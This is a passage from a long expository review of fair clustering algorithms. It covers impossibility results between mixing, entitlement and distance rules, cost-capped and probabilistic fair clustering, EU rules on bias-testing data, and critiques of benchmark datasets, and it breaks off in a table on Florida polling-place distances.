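In *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026) explain why someone might want both rules. A voting group with a wide range of opinions loses much of its value if its representatives all come from one background and act in their own interests. Diverse representatives are also less useful if peer pressure within one-sided groups can sway them.

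The 2023 method picked representative centres, assigned people to them, and then split clusters to replace any centres that nobody used. The splitting doubled its approximation factor for k-center from 4 to 8. Funk and colleagues avoid splitting by rerouting people so that every chosen centre receives somebody, which brings the factor back to 4. They also give the first constant-factor guarantees for polynomial-time algorithms on k-median (10.081) and k-means (about 325). In each case, the mix in a cluster may be off by up to two people per group. The factor of 325 is of theoretical interest, but a planner can learn almost nothing from it about the result on real data.

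### Two villages with no joint solution

Mixing is much harder to combine with rules about distance. Suppose there are two clinics and two villages 50 km apart, one with 100 Red people and the other with 100 Blue people. For simplicity, assume everyone in a village lives at the same spot.

Each person has 100 people at distance zero, counting themselves, so everyone's neighbourhood radius is zero. Under the neighbourhood condition, each village must therefore have a clinic and nobody may travel. Equal-cost clustering requires the same plan, because it gives both groups an average distance of zero. But if each clinic's patients must be half Red and half Blue, somebody has to travel.

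Loosening the distance rules does not help, because a thousand times zero is still zero. Loosening the mixing rule hardly helps either. At least one clinic has 100 or more patients, and the rule calls for at least 50 from each group. Even if a group could be 49 people short, that clinic would need at least one Red patient and one Blue patient, and one of them would have to travel 50 km.

The proof that entitlement conflicts with exact mixing needs at least five centres. Suppose 1,000 people live in two distant villages, 500 Red in one and 500 Blue in the other, and there are five clinics. The clinics in at least one village must together serve 500 or more people. Under exact mixing, at least 250 of those people come from the other village. Any 200 people can claim a clinic, and all 250 would prefer one in their own village.

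Centre representation can conflict with the same three rules. Suppose three villages of 100 people each share three clinics, and two villages are entirely Blue while the third is half Red and half Green. If each group must supply a centre, the Red and Green centres are both in the third village, so one Blue village has no clinic. The conflict comes from rounding, because Red and Green people each make up a sixth of the population, which would entitle each group to half a centre.

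In these proofs, distance means the distance to the clinic a person has to use. Funk and colleagues say that their method can also combine mixing with the neighbourhood condition, but they apply the condition only to where the centres are, so their result is consistent with the two-village example. With one clinic in each village, everyone has a clinic nearby, and their version is satisfied even if half of each village has to use the clinic 50 km away.

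### Two rules that nearly imply each other

Entitlement and the neighbourhood condition are much more compatible. Kellerhals and Peters proved that any set of centres that satisfies entitlement within a factor of $\alpha$ also satisfies the neighbourhood condition within a factor of $1+\alpha$, provided a centre can be placed wherever a person lives.

The proof starts with a person $j$ whose neighbourhood radius is $r$. At least $n/k$ people live within $r$ of $j$, enough to claim a centre at $j$'s home. Since this group has no valid complaint, at least one member, $i$, has a centre within $\alpha\,d(i,j)$. Person $j$ can reach that centre by way of $i$, a distance of at most $(1+\alpha)\,d(i,j)$, which is no more than $(1+\alpha)\,r$.

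In the other direction, suppose every person has a centre within $\beta$ times their radius, and a set of $n/k$ people would prefer a site $c$. Let $D$ be the distance from $c to the member farthest from it. Everyone in the set is within $2D$ of that member, so the member's neighbourhood radius is at most $2D$ and they have a centre within $2\beta D$. Moving to $c$ would shorten their trip by a factor of at most $2\beta$, so the centres satisfy entitlement within a factor of $2\beta$. If centres can only be placed at people's homes, the factor improves to $1+\beta$.

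Greedy capture satisfies entitlement within a factor of 2.41, so it also satisfies the neighbourhood condition within 3.41. Kellerhals and Peters add that proving one of the two rules incompatible with a third removes the need for a separate proof for the other. This holds for rules about where the centres are, but not for rules about who uses them. In the example of two villages with 100 people each, suppose 50 people from each village use the other's clinic. All 100 travellers go beyond their neighbourhood radius, but the 50 from each village are too few to claim a clinic.

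### A comparison with risk scores

Dickerson and colleagues compare their question with a well-known result about risk scores, such as predictions of who will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that two reasonable conditions usually conflict. The first, calibration, means that about 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't. This condition is also called balance, but it is unrelated to balance in clustering. Both conditions can hold exactly only if the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

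As with risk scores, a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict between clustering definitions. The clustering results are weaker, however, because they show only that some datasets have no joint solution, whereas the risk-score conflict arises in every dataset outside the two special cases. On the clinic road, sending all fifteen households to km 4 satisfies mixing, entitlement and the neighbourhood condition, but leaves the second clinic unused. Mixing and equal-cost clustering can't both have their best outcome there, though the loss is limited. Requiring mixing raises the minimum for the larger of the two group averages from 2 km to 4 km.

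### How high the price of fairness can go

Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* that the price of fairness for mixing has no upper limit. Suppose the Red households live at km 100 instead of km 10. The best unconstrained plan now gives them their own clinic, and total travel is 24 km. The exactly mixed plan with the least travel still has clinics at km 0 and km 4, and its total is 300 km, so the price of fairness is 300/24, or 12.5. If the Red households lived at km 1,000, it would be 125.

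Requiring entitlement can worsen a clustering just as much. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* gives cases where every clustering that satisfies entitlement is arbitrarily far from the best on all three standard objectives. In the earlier example of two pairs of neighbours and two isolated people, the clustering is about 50 times worse than the best one, and this ratio grows as the isolated people move farther away.

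Equal-cost clustering can increase the total distance only by a limited factor, which depends only on the sizes of the groups. Let $T$ be the lowest possible total distance, $n$ the number of people and $s$ the size of the smallest group. Under the plan with total $T$, no group's average can exceed $T/s$. The largest average under equal-cost clustering is no higher than that, so its total is at most $nT/s$, or $n/s$ times the lowest possible. In the road example this factor is at most 15/3, or 5, however far away the Red households live. If the smallest group makes up one person in a thousand, the limit is 1,000, so the limit is useful to planners only when every group is fairly large.

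### Minimising unfairness under a cost cap

Because a fairness requirement can raise the clustering cost without limit, Esmaeili and colleagues let the planner set the highest acceptable cost. The algorithm then makes the clusters as well mixed as it can within that limit. The researchers connect this approach to the legal defence of business necessity.

Since perfect mixing may not fit the budget, each group $h$ gets an error $v_h$, the smallest number for which

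$$(l_h-v_h)\,|C_i|\ \le\ |C_i^h|\ \le\ (u_h+v_h)\,|C_i|\qquad\text{for every centre } i.$$

The planner still has to decide how to combine the groups' errors. The utilitarian version minimises their sum, and the egalitarian version minimises the largest. The leximin version also minimises the largest error, then breaks ties by the second largest, then the third, and so on. Suppose three feasible plans produce these errors, in percentage points.

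| Plan | Errors for the three groups | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 0 | 18 | 9 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |
| C | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 8 |

Plan A is best under the utilitarian version, B and C tie under the egalitarian version, and C is best under leximin. With two groups and symmetric limits, the versions agree because any excess of one group is a shortage of the other.

The algorithm picks centres without using colour, then uses linear programs to search for the smallest errors that fit the budget. For the egalitarian version, its largest error exceeds the best possible by little more than $2/L$, where $L$ is the size of the smallest cluster the budget allows. This is close to the best any fast algorithm can do, since getting within $1/(8L)$ is NP-hard. In tests on census data, the smallest cluster had 159 people, so two misplaced people made little difference.

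The algorithm is guaranteed to keep the clustering cost within the cap only if the centres are already fixed. If it also has to choose the centres, the total can be up to $2+\alpha$ times the cap, where $\alpha$ is the approximation factor of the ordinary clustering method. Even with a perfect method ($\alpha=1$), a health service that set a cap of 25 km could in theory get a plan with 75 km of travel.

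### The whole trade-off curve

A planner may not know what cap to set before seeing how much travel each level of mixing requires. If the health service cares only about total travel and the mix at each clinic, only four plans for the road are worth considering, all with clinics at km 0 and km 4.

| Total distance | Red share at km 0 | Red share at km 4 | Largest gap from 20% | Price of fairness |
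|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km | 0% | 33.3% | 20 points | 1 |
| 22 km | 14.3% | 25% | 5.7 points | 1.22 |
| 26 km | 16.7% | 22.2% | 3.3 points | 1.44 |
| 30 km | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1.67 |

The first 4 km of extra travel removes more than two-thirds of the gap, and the next 4 km removes much less. With a cap of 25 km, the health service would get the 22 km plan. The equal-cost plan, at 24 km, is also under the cap, but its clinic at km 10 is entirely Red, 80 percentage points above the target, so a method that only measures mixing would rank that plan last.

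Such a list of plans is called a Pareto front. It leaves out every plan that another plan matches or beats on both counts. *The Fairness-Quality Trade-off in Clustering* (Hakim, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the whole front when the centres are fixed and approximates it when they are not. The algorithm works because most measures of mixing depend only on how many members of each group are in each cluster, a table of numbers that the paper calls a pattern. With two clinics on the road, the one at km 0 can have from 0 to 12 Blue patients and from 0 to 3 Red ones, which makes 52 patterns. The algorithm adds people one at a time, keeping the assignment with the lowest clustering cost for each pattern. At the end, it discards any pattern that is less fair than one with a lower clustering cost.

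The running time grows like $k\,n^{l(k-1)}$, where $l$ is the number of groups. The computation is trivial for fifteen households, but takes about $5\times10^{24}$ steps for 1,000 people, two groups and five clusters. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* therefore calls the method highly impractical. Hakim and colleagues show that exponential time is unavoidable in general, partly because the front can contain exponentially many plans. They also offer a faster but less accurate alternative that runs the method of Esmaeili and colleagues repeatedly with different caps. *A Stochastic Alternating Balance k-Means Algorithm for Fair Clustering* (2021) approximates the front for k-means in another way and reports the expected conflict between cost and balance.

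Hakim and colleagues did find one measure of mixing for which a fast algorithm can compute the whole front. With two groups, it adds up the differences between the numbers of Red and Blue people in each cluster. They recommend it only when the groups are about equal in size, and the road example shows why. The unconstrained plan has differences of 6 and 3, which add up to 9. No plan can have a lower total, since there are nine more Blue households than Red ones, so by this measure the plan is already perfectly fair even though it has no Red patients at km 0.

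### Setting the trade-off directly

In many methods, the user chooses a weight, and the method minimises the cost plus the weight times the unfairness. Mantuano and colleagues object that this gives only coarse and indirect control. In the road example, if unfairness is measured as the largest gap, no weight makes the 26 km plan the best. The weight would have to be above 1.68 for that plan to beat the 22 km one, and below 1.2 for it to beat the 30 km one.

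Their tolerance $\lambda$, introduced earlier, sets the required balance directly, as $1-\lambda$ times the balance of the whole population. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight in welfare-centric clustering.) A tolerance of 0.2 requires a balance of 0.2 on the road, which gives the 26 km plan, and a tolerance of one third gives the 22 km plan. The user still has to know what a balance of 0.2 means for patients, but does get the balance they asked for.

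Another approach starts from an existing clustering. A company may have used its customer segments for years and want to make them fair with as little disruption as possible. Chatterjee (2025), in *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering*, studies how to find the fair clustering closest to the existing one. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) defines a clustering as fair if every cluster has exactly the same ratio of groups as the population. The distance between two clusterings is the number of pairs of people who share a cluster in one but not in the other.

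The fifteen households form 105 pairs. Going from the unconstrained plan to the mixed one changes 36 of them, and no exactly mixed clustering changes fewer. Finding the closest fair clustering is NP-hard when two groups differ in size, but approximation algorithms exist. Vakilian listed the extension to more than two groups as an open question, and Chatterjee's thesis gives nearly linear-time algorithms for any number of groups.

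Counting pairs makes sense when the old clusters are worth preserving for their own sake, or when nobody has a good measure of distance. It would be a poor guide for assigning households to clinics, because sending a household 100 km away counts the same as sending it next door if the same pairs change.

### How often the conflicts arise in real data

The proofs of incompatibility use villages in which all the residents belong to the same group and live at the same point. Someone clustering bank customers by age and income could reasonably object that real data rarely look like this. Men and women, for instance, are spread throughout most datasets, so a cluster can include both without joining people who are far apart.

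Some of the evidence supports this reply. Dickerson and colleagues tested mixing and centre representation together on 20,000 census records, with sex as the protected attribute. Their methods met the centre requirement exactly and came close to the mixing limits. Imposing both requirements sometimes worsened the clustering objective considerably, but by about as much as mixing alone. An algorithm for centre representation alone worsened the objective less, but it could break the mixing limits by more than five times as much as clustering that ignored the protected attribute. A second census dataset with three age groups gave similar results. Adding representative centres to a mixed clustering took less than a hundredth of the time needed to produce that clustering.

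Those tests cover the two rules that are compatible in theory. The evidence on mixing and group costs is more indirect. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues described earlier, mixing barely affected the worst-served group in census and bank records but greatly harmed it in the iris data. Karra and colleagues pursued their two aims together with only a modest rise in the clustering objective, but neither aim requires mixed clusters. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (2025), which introduces a method for mixing, acknowledges that its approach may overlook individual fairness and the balance of costs between groups. None of these papers measures how often mixing and a distance rule are impossible to satisfy together on real datasets.

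Some sets of requirements are impossible to satisfy together on real data. *Fair Clustering with Minimum Representation Constraints* (2024) added a rule that each cluster must have at least 80% of an equal share of the data. On a dataset about voting, the algorithm proved within 30 seconds that no clustering met both this rule and the fairness requirement. On the other datasets, the clustering cost rose modestly, though by more than fairness alone had added. Many planners would regard a rule about cluster size as an ordinary practical need.

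The reply is weakest for race and physical location. Dickerson and colleagues note in their later critique that the two are strongly correlated, so a school plan with mixed clusters could send many pupils a long way. People are also most likely to ask for mixed schools in segregated cities, which look a lot like the two villages.

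## Which groups count and who is known to belong to them

Everyone in the two villages is either Red or Blue, and the planner knows which. A real planner must first choose which attributes to protect, how to sort people into categories, and which population to base the groups' target shares on. Equal-cost clustering has no target shares, but its averages still depend on whom the planner includes. Suppose two more Red households live at km 4 and have never registered with the health service. Adding them to the data lowers the average Red trip under the unconstrained plan from 6 km to 3.6 km, although nobody's trip has changed.

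### Choosing the attributes

Race and sex are on almost every list of protected attributes. Whether age belongs there is less clear. Anti-discrimination law often covers it, but a pension adviser has good reason to group clients by age. Unlike a rule that favours one race, a rule that favours older people may also even out over a lifetime, because most people pass through every age.

When region stands in for ethnicity or class, balancing clusters by region may protect people. But region also determines how far away a clinic is, so a health service that required every clinic to serve every region equally would send patients across the country.

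An employer may be able to judge from a career break how recent an applicant's skills are. Women take more of these breaks than men, so an employer who clusters applicants by career history is partly sorting them by sex. Requiring half of every shortlist to be women would not fully solve this, because the employer could fill that half with women who had never taken a break.

Deleting an attribute from the data does not avoid the choice of which groups count. Mantuano and colleagues call deletion generally ineffective, citing 2024 research on a system that ranked college applicants, where removing race made the pool of top-ranked applicants less diverse without raising its academic merit.

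In *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, Esmaeili and colleagues treat ordered attributes such as age as numbers, and require the average in each cluster to stay close to the average for everyone. Balancing census records by age raised the k-means cost by less than 5%. Balancing credit card clients by credit raised it by up to 25%, perhaps because credit is correlated with the other facts in the records. Such correlations may exist because the attribute is relevant to the task, or because past discrimination has affected everything else in the record. Balancing the attribute raises the k-means cost substantially in both cases, so the size of the increase does not show whether the attribute should be balanced.

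A fairness test that compares average ages can also approve a cluster that leaves out a whole age group. If the overall average is 45, a cluster with equal numbers of 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds passes, even though it includes no one in middle age.

### Sorting people into categories

Mantuano and colleagues assume that each person belongs to exactly one group per attribute. Someone with one Red parent and one Blue parent therefore has to count as Red, Blue, or a member of a third group that somebody must create.

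Researchers sometimes merge categories to suit an algorithm. Esmaeili and colleagues combined single and divorced bank clients because one of their methods handles only two groups. In census data, they merged the rarest age group with its neighbour because it was too small for another method.

Merging groups into one category can hide the exclusion of one of them. Suppose a bank has 600 married, 280 single and 120 divorced clients. With single and divorced clients in one category, a cluster of 60 married and 40 single clients matches the bank's overall proportions. Yet it contains no divorced clients, when a proportionate number would be 12.

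Computational difficulty is another reason to use few categories. According to *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups*, an algorithm can efficiently find the fair clustering closest to an existing one when there are two groups of equal size. With more than two groups, the problem is NP-hard, even if the groups are all the same size.

### Applicants or city residents

Suppose a city is 30% Red, but only 150 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are. The employer will interview 100 people.

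| Reference population | Red interviewees | Blue interviewees | Share of Red applicants interviewed | Share of Blue applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 15 | 85 | 10% | 10% |
| City residents | 30 | 70 | 20% | 8.2% |

The first target treats the applicants alike but does not correct for whatever caused so few Red people to apply. The second does correct for it, but gives a Red applicant more than twice the chance of a Blue one. There is a good case for the second target if Red residents stayed away because the employer had a record of rejecting them, and a weaker one if most of them lack a licence that the job requires.

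Proportional mixing cannot use the city's shares for every cluster. All 1,000 applicants must be placed in a cluster, and 150 Red applicants are enough for only five clusters of 100 at 30% each, which would leave the other five with no Red members. A rule about the composition of every cluster therefore cannot correct for people missing from the data, because it only distributes those who are in it. Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a footnote to *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* that the dataset's shares should ideally match the population's and often may not.

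### People who belong to two groups at once

A clustering can be perfectly balanced by sex and by race and still have a cluster that contains no one of a particular race and sex. Suppose 100 applicants fall into two clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red women | 25 | 0 |
| Red men | 0 | 25 |
| Blue women | 0 | 25 |
| Blue men | 25 | 0 |

Each cluster is half female and half Red, so the clustering exactly meets the limits on both sex and race. If the employer interviews only cluster 1, no Red men or Blue women get interviews.

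A US court considered a similar pattern in 1976, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid people off by seniority, Black women were among the first to lose their jobs. The court refused to treat Black women as a separate group, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, all of them white.

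A planner can avoid this by treating every combination as a separate group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five races and six age bands make 60 groups. Among 3,000 people, the average group would have 50 members, who could be spread across at most 50 clusters, and many real groups would be much smaller. Adding religion and disability would leave some groups with a single member. Rules for groups that small are in effect rules for individuals, and definitions that need no group labels may work better.

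The planner could instead protect only those combinations that have suffered a distinct disadvantage. That seems a reasonable limit, but it requires someone to have checked each combination for disadvantage. For example, an employer who never counts Black women separately will find no evidence that they need protection.

### Clustering with uncertain labels

So far the planner has at least known everyone's category. Often the planner has only an estimate, for example from a model that predicts a news article's political viewpoint. *Probabilistic Fair Clustering* gives each person $j$ a probability $p_j^h$ of belonging to group $h$, and applies the mixing limits to the expected number of members:

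$$l_h\,|C_i|\ \le\ \sum_{j\in C_i} p_j^h\ \le\ u_h\,|C_i|\qquad\text{for every centre } i \text{ and every group } h.$$

Ten people who each have a 70% chance of being Red count as seven Red people. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the same as the ordinary rule.

For two groups, Esmaeili and colleagues follow Bera and colleagues: they keep the centres from ordinary clustering and reassign people among them, with a similar guarantee on the clustering objective. They sort the people at each centre by their probability of being Red before rounding fractional assignments to whole ones, so that rounding mostly exchanges people with similar probabilities. The expected number of Red people in each cluster then misses its limits by at most one.

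Researchers tested the new method on 4,521 bank clients whose marital status they knew. They deliberately made the labels uncertain, giving each a 70% or 80% probability of being correct. Ordinary k-means violated the limits by as many as 25 people in expectation. The new method violated them by less than one, and the price of fairness stayed below 1.02.

A simpler approach is to give everyone their likelier label and run an ordinary fair algorithm. In the same tests, this could also produce well-mixed clusters, but they fit the data much less closely. It fails completely if everybody has a 51% chance of being Red, because it then labels them all Red and no cluster can be about half Blue.

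With more than two groups, the method of Esmaeili and colleagues requires every cluster to be large. It draws a label for each person at random, using that person's probabilities, then solves the ordinary fair clustering problem with those labels. Clusters must be large so that the errors in the independent draws mostly cancel out. In a test on 100,000 census records with five clusters, a classifier predicted people's age groups correctly about 68% of the time. The price of fairness was higher than on the bank data, but below 1.5.

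### Fair on average and unfair in fact

When Esmaeili and colleagues made the group labels in the bank data less accurate, satisfying the fairness rule worsened the clustering less. When the labels were no better than coin tosses, satisfying the rule did not worsen the clustering at all. The rule is looser when the planner has less information about who belongs to which group.

Suppose the health service knows that a fifth of households are Red but not which ones, so it gives each household a 20% chance of being Red. Under the unconstrained plan, the clinic at km 0 serves six households, of which an expected 1.2 are Red, and the clinic at km 4 serves nine, of which an expected 1.8 are Red. Both clinics are 20% Red in expectation, so the plan passes, even though all three Red households use the clinic at km 4.

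Duppala and colleagues make the same objection using an example of 14 data points, each equally likely to be Red or Blue. If the target is for each cluster to be half Red and half Blue, any clustering is fair in expectation. Yet one cluster could turn out to be all Red and another all Blue.

How worrying this is depends on whether the uncertainties are independent. If each person's colour were decided by a separate coin toss, two clusters of seven would each have a single colour only once in 4,096 times, and a cluster of 1,000 would nearly always have between 450 and 550 Red members. If the planner instead knows only that each of two neighbourhoods is entirely one colour, and not which is which, every resident still has an even chance of being Red, but clusters that follow the neighbourhoods are certain to have a single colour each. Clustering puts similar people together, so this kind of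 dependence is likely. Duppala and colleagues also note that a classifier may make most of its mistakes about one kind of person, perhaps because it had few examples of that kind to learn from.

### Planning for every possible error

Their remedy replaces the probabilities with caps on the number of wrong labels. For each group $h$, the planner sets $m_h^-$, the maximum number of people labelled $h$ who really belong to another group, and $m_h^+$, the maximum number of people with other labels who really belong to $h$. The clustering must then meet the mixing limits under every relabelling that these caps allow.

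For five groups and 10,000 people, this method needs at most ten numbers, while the probabilistic method needs at least 40,000. The caps can also differ between groups, which matters if people tend to report belonging to a group with higher status.

Checking each relabelling separately would be impossible for a large dataset. Even four people, two with each label, have 12 possible relabellings if up to two Red labels and one Blue label may be wrong. But the worst case for any cluster is that all the errors of one kind fall inside it, so two conditions per group are enough:

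$$\frac{|C_i^h|+m_h^+}{|C_i|}\le u_h\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|C_i^h|-m_h^-}{|C_i|}\ge l_h.$$

For k-center, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Guess $R$, the longest distance in the best clustering that meets these conditions.
2. Open a centre at any person's location, remove everyone within $2R$, and repeat until nobody is left.
3. Use a linear program to assign people to centres within $3R$ under the two conditions, then a network flow to make the assignments whole.
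4. Search for the smallest $R$ at which this works with at most $k$ centres.

As with centre representation, spacing the centres more than $2R$ apart allows at most $k$ of them and gives an approximation factor of 3. Each cluster in the best solution can again move as a block to an opened centre. Merging blocks makes the conditions easier to meet, because the merged cluster has to allow for the same number of errors as each block did.

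This protection requires large clusters. Suppose half of 1,000 people are Red, each group may have 20 wrong labels, and every cluster must be between 40% and 60% Red. A cluster of 200 with 100 Red labels just passes, since the true number could be anywhere from 80 to 120. Any smaller cluster fails, so there can be at most five clusters. On the clinic road, the rule cannot be guaranteed if even one Red label may be wrong, because one of the two clinics has at most one household with a Red label, and that label could be the mistake.

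Rounding to whole people adds a further error in the shares of at most 2 divided by the sum of the $m_h^-$ values. For two groups, this bound is 5 percentage points if each has 20 possible errors, but 100 points, which guarantees nothing, if each has only one. The bound is so loose in the second case because the clusters may be so small that moving one person greatly changes the shares.

Duppala and colleagues tested their method on census and bank data with ten centres, allowing for errors in 1% to 10% of the labels. Their method's fairness violations were at or very near zero, while those of Bera and colleagues' method and the probabilistic method reached 60 percentage points. Its k-center objective value was higher, and therefore worse, and rose with the number of possible errors, as the algorithm opened fewer centres.

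The scoring suited the new method. It assumed the most damaging errors possible for Bera and colleagues' method. For the probabilistic method, it changed the labels of all of a group's members in a cluster together, which that method does not rule out but was not designed to withstand. The results therefore show how much damage concentrated errors can do, but are little evidence of how often they occur. A planner who expects scattered errors would be making sacrifices to guard against something very unlikely.

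Duppala and colleagues also criticise Chhabra and colleagues' 2023 defence against deliberate tampering, which assumes that an attacker can change labels only within a fixed set of people. The planner would rarely know who was in that set. More recent work on fair clustering often takes everyone's label as given, including *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Mantuano and colleagues.

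### Data that a planner may not hold

Group labels are often missing because the law or company policy forbids recording them. Esmaeili and colleagues note that a US bank may not be allowed to store sensitive attributes, a problem that became widely known in 2019 during a dispute over whether Apple's credit card treated women unfairly. To check for bias, the bank or an outside firm may have to infer each client's group from other data, and this inference can itself be biased.

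Suppose a bank has 100 clients in each of two neighbourhoods and labels everyone in the north Red and everyone in the south Blue.

| | Red clients approved | Blue clients approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 35 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| South | 5 of 20 | 45 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The bank approves 40% of Red clients and 60% of Blue ones, but according to the inferred labels it approves half of each group and has nothing to correct. Although the labels are right for 80% of clients, they don't show the gap because it lies within each neighbourhood. If the bank also used those labels to mix its clusters, it might move people between clusters without reducing the gap.

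There is a good reason to refuse to collect data on clients' race or religion, because someone could use it to harm them. But the refusal also deprives those clients of the best evidence that a bank is treating them badly.

### What EU law now permits

The European Union has tried to allow checks for balance between groups while limiting the danger. Its data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health. These categories do not include sex or age, so a company can check for balance by sex under the ordinary rules. The AI Act of 2024 already let providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias.

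The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, widened this permission through a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's stated reason is that bias can arise there too, for example in risk scores for people applying for public permits or licences. In its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper expects companies to use the permission to test recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

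The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not pass them to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies had urged in January that such use remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, National Law Review reports.

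Article 4a does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed it to December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, a company can usually choose not to look for bias without breaching the AI Act.

These conditions suit an audit better than they suit most fair clustering algorithms. An auditor inside a bank could compare the labels with the finished clusters, report the result and delete the labels. A mixing algorithm needs the labels every time it forms new clusters, and it is unclear whether this would count as correcting a bias or as a permanent use of race. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent a bank from sending its labels to an outside auditor. The permission applies only to AI systems and models, which may not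 include a simple calculation of where to put two clinics.

The rules may change again. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on a separate bill to simplify data protection law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, but they still had to negotiate the final text. Neither law obliges anyone to state their race, so if the health service asked and several households declined, it would still have to estimate who was Red.

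## What tests and real uses show

There is little evidence that any of these fairness rules has made anyone better off. Most published tests cluster old records in which each person's group is already known, and nobody acts on the clusters. Studies of polling places and school boundaries come closer to real decisions. One school district has approved a new map after working with researchers, but it will not use the map to assign pupils until the 2027–28 school year.

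### The usual test

A researcher with a new algorithm usually tests it on a public dataset about people, most often from the UCI repository, an online collection for machine learning research. Popular choices are Bank, Diabetes, and two sets of US census records called Adult and Census. The researcher picks a protected attribute, such as sex, and a few other attributes for measuring the distance between records. The researcher then clusters the records with the new algorithm and some older ones, using several values of $k$, and compares their clustering cost, balance and running time.

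Dickerson and colleagues doubt that such tests reveal much about fairness. Some of the datasets are around two decades old, and it is unclear whether they all suit clustering. They argue that a convincing test would start with a clustering that had demonstrably treated some group unfairly and show that a fair algorithm reduced the harm, though they admit this is hard to do. *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, which builds on their critique, still tested its algorithms on census and credit card records.

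They also object to how researchers choose $k$, the number of clusters. Many papers try a range of values to check that an algorithm's guarantees hold, although a dataset may have a natural number of clusters. A large $k$ makes ordinary clustering look less fair. With one cluster per person, for example, no cluster is mixed. Chierichetti and colleagues found single-group clusters in their bank data from $k=12$ onwards, but if the clients fall into four types, a bank would have no reason to use twelve clusters.

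Even the type of clustering varies. One team applied k-means to the Bank dataset, while another used hierarchical clustering, which arranges clusters inside larger clusters. The two methods can give very different results, but researchers rarely explain why theirs suits the data or report the rise in clustering cost for each group.

Researchers can reply that these tests evaluate algorithms, not policies. For example, comparing Bera and colleagues' method with fairlets on bank data is useful whether or not any bank should balance its clusters by marital status. Shared datasets also let other researchers repeat the comparison.

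This is a good defence of claims about which algorithm is faster or finds a lower cost. It does not support a general claim that the price of fairness is low, because that price depends on the data. In the tests on group costs described earlier, mixing did little harm in census and bank records but a great deal in the iris data. Dickerson and colleagues are just as cautious about pessimistic results, because proofs that the price of fairness has no upper limit rely on worst cases, and only realistic data can show what it usually is.

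### Balancing diabetes patients

The Diabetes dataset, which contains records from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008, is the clearest example Dickerson and colleagues give of an unsuitable test. Chierichetti and colleagues and Backurs and colleagues both used it to test proportional mixing. Dickerson and colleagues object that differences between groups may be medically informative, so mixing the groups could lead a doctor to miss those differences or draw the wrong conclusion.

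Suppose a hospital clusters 500 women and 500 men with diabetes. An ordinary algorithm finds a cluster of 100 patients who react badly to a certain drug, 80 of them women. The reaction affects 16% of the women and 4% of the men, which a doctor would want to know. Exact mixing requires the cluster to be half female, so the algorithm has to replace 30 of the women with 30 men whose records look different. The cluster now contains 10% of each sex and no longer shows that women are more likely to react badly.

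The same would happen with any other pattern in the records, because clusters that all have exactly the same mix of sexes can never show that a condition is more common in one sex. Exact mixing protects people when a bank offers loans to whole clusters, but it defeats the purpose of looking for patterns in disease.

Mixing might still make sense if the hospital used the clusters to share out something scarce, such as home visits from a nurse, but equal shares would be fair only if women and men needed the visits equally often. Equal-cost clustering would suit the medical task better. It would require the typical patients at the centres to represent women about as accurately as men, and it would not have to break up the cluster of 80 women and 20 men.

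The researchers chose both the dataset and the rule, and these tests did not affect any patient's treatment. A hospital might wrongly take a successful test on diabetes records as a sign that the method is suitable for diabetes patients.

### Polling places in Florida and North Carolina

Dickerson and colleagues single out one study as a thorough application of fair clustering. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) examined how far voters in Florida and North Carolina had to travel to vote in the 2020 election, then computed alternative voting sites. Both states publish voter lists that include race. After matching addresses to map coordinates, the researchers could analyse 11.8 million voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina.

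They used equal-cost k-median, with each racial category on the voter list as a group. The algorithm could open polling places at existing sites, schools and libraries. Its linear program couldn't handle millions of voters, so the researchers first drew a small weighted sample from each group. They chose the samples so that, for any set of sites, each group's average distance in the sample was close to its true average. If every group's average is within 1% of the truth, the largest average is too, so a good plan for the sample is also good for the whole state.

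The results for the three largest groups in Florida were as follows.

| Group | Average distance in 2020 | Median ratio to nearest school or library in 2020 | Average distance under the equal-cost plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.26 miles | 1.09 | 0.91 miles |
| Hispanic | 0.89 miles | 1.26 | 0.58 miles |
| Black | 0.87 miles | 1.24 | 0.60 miles |

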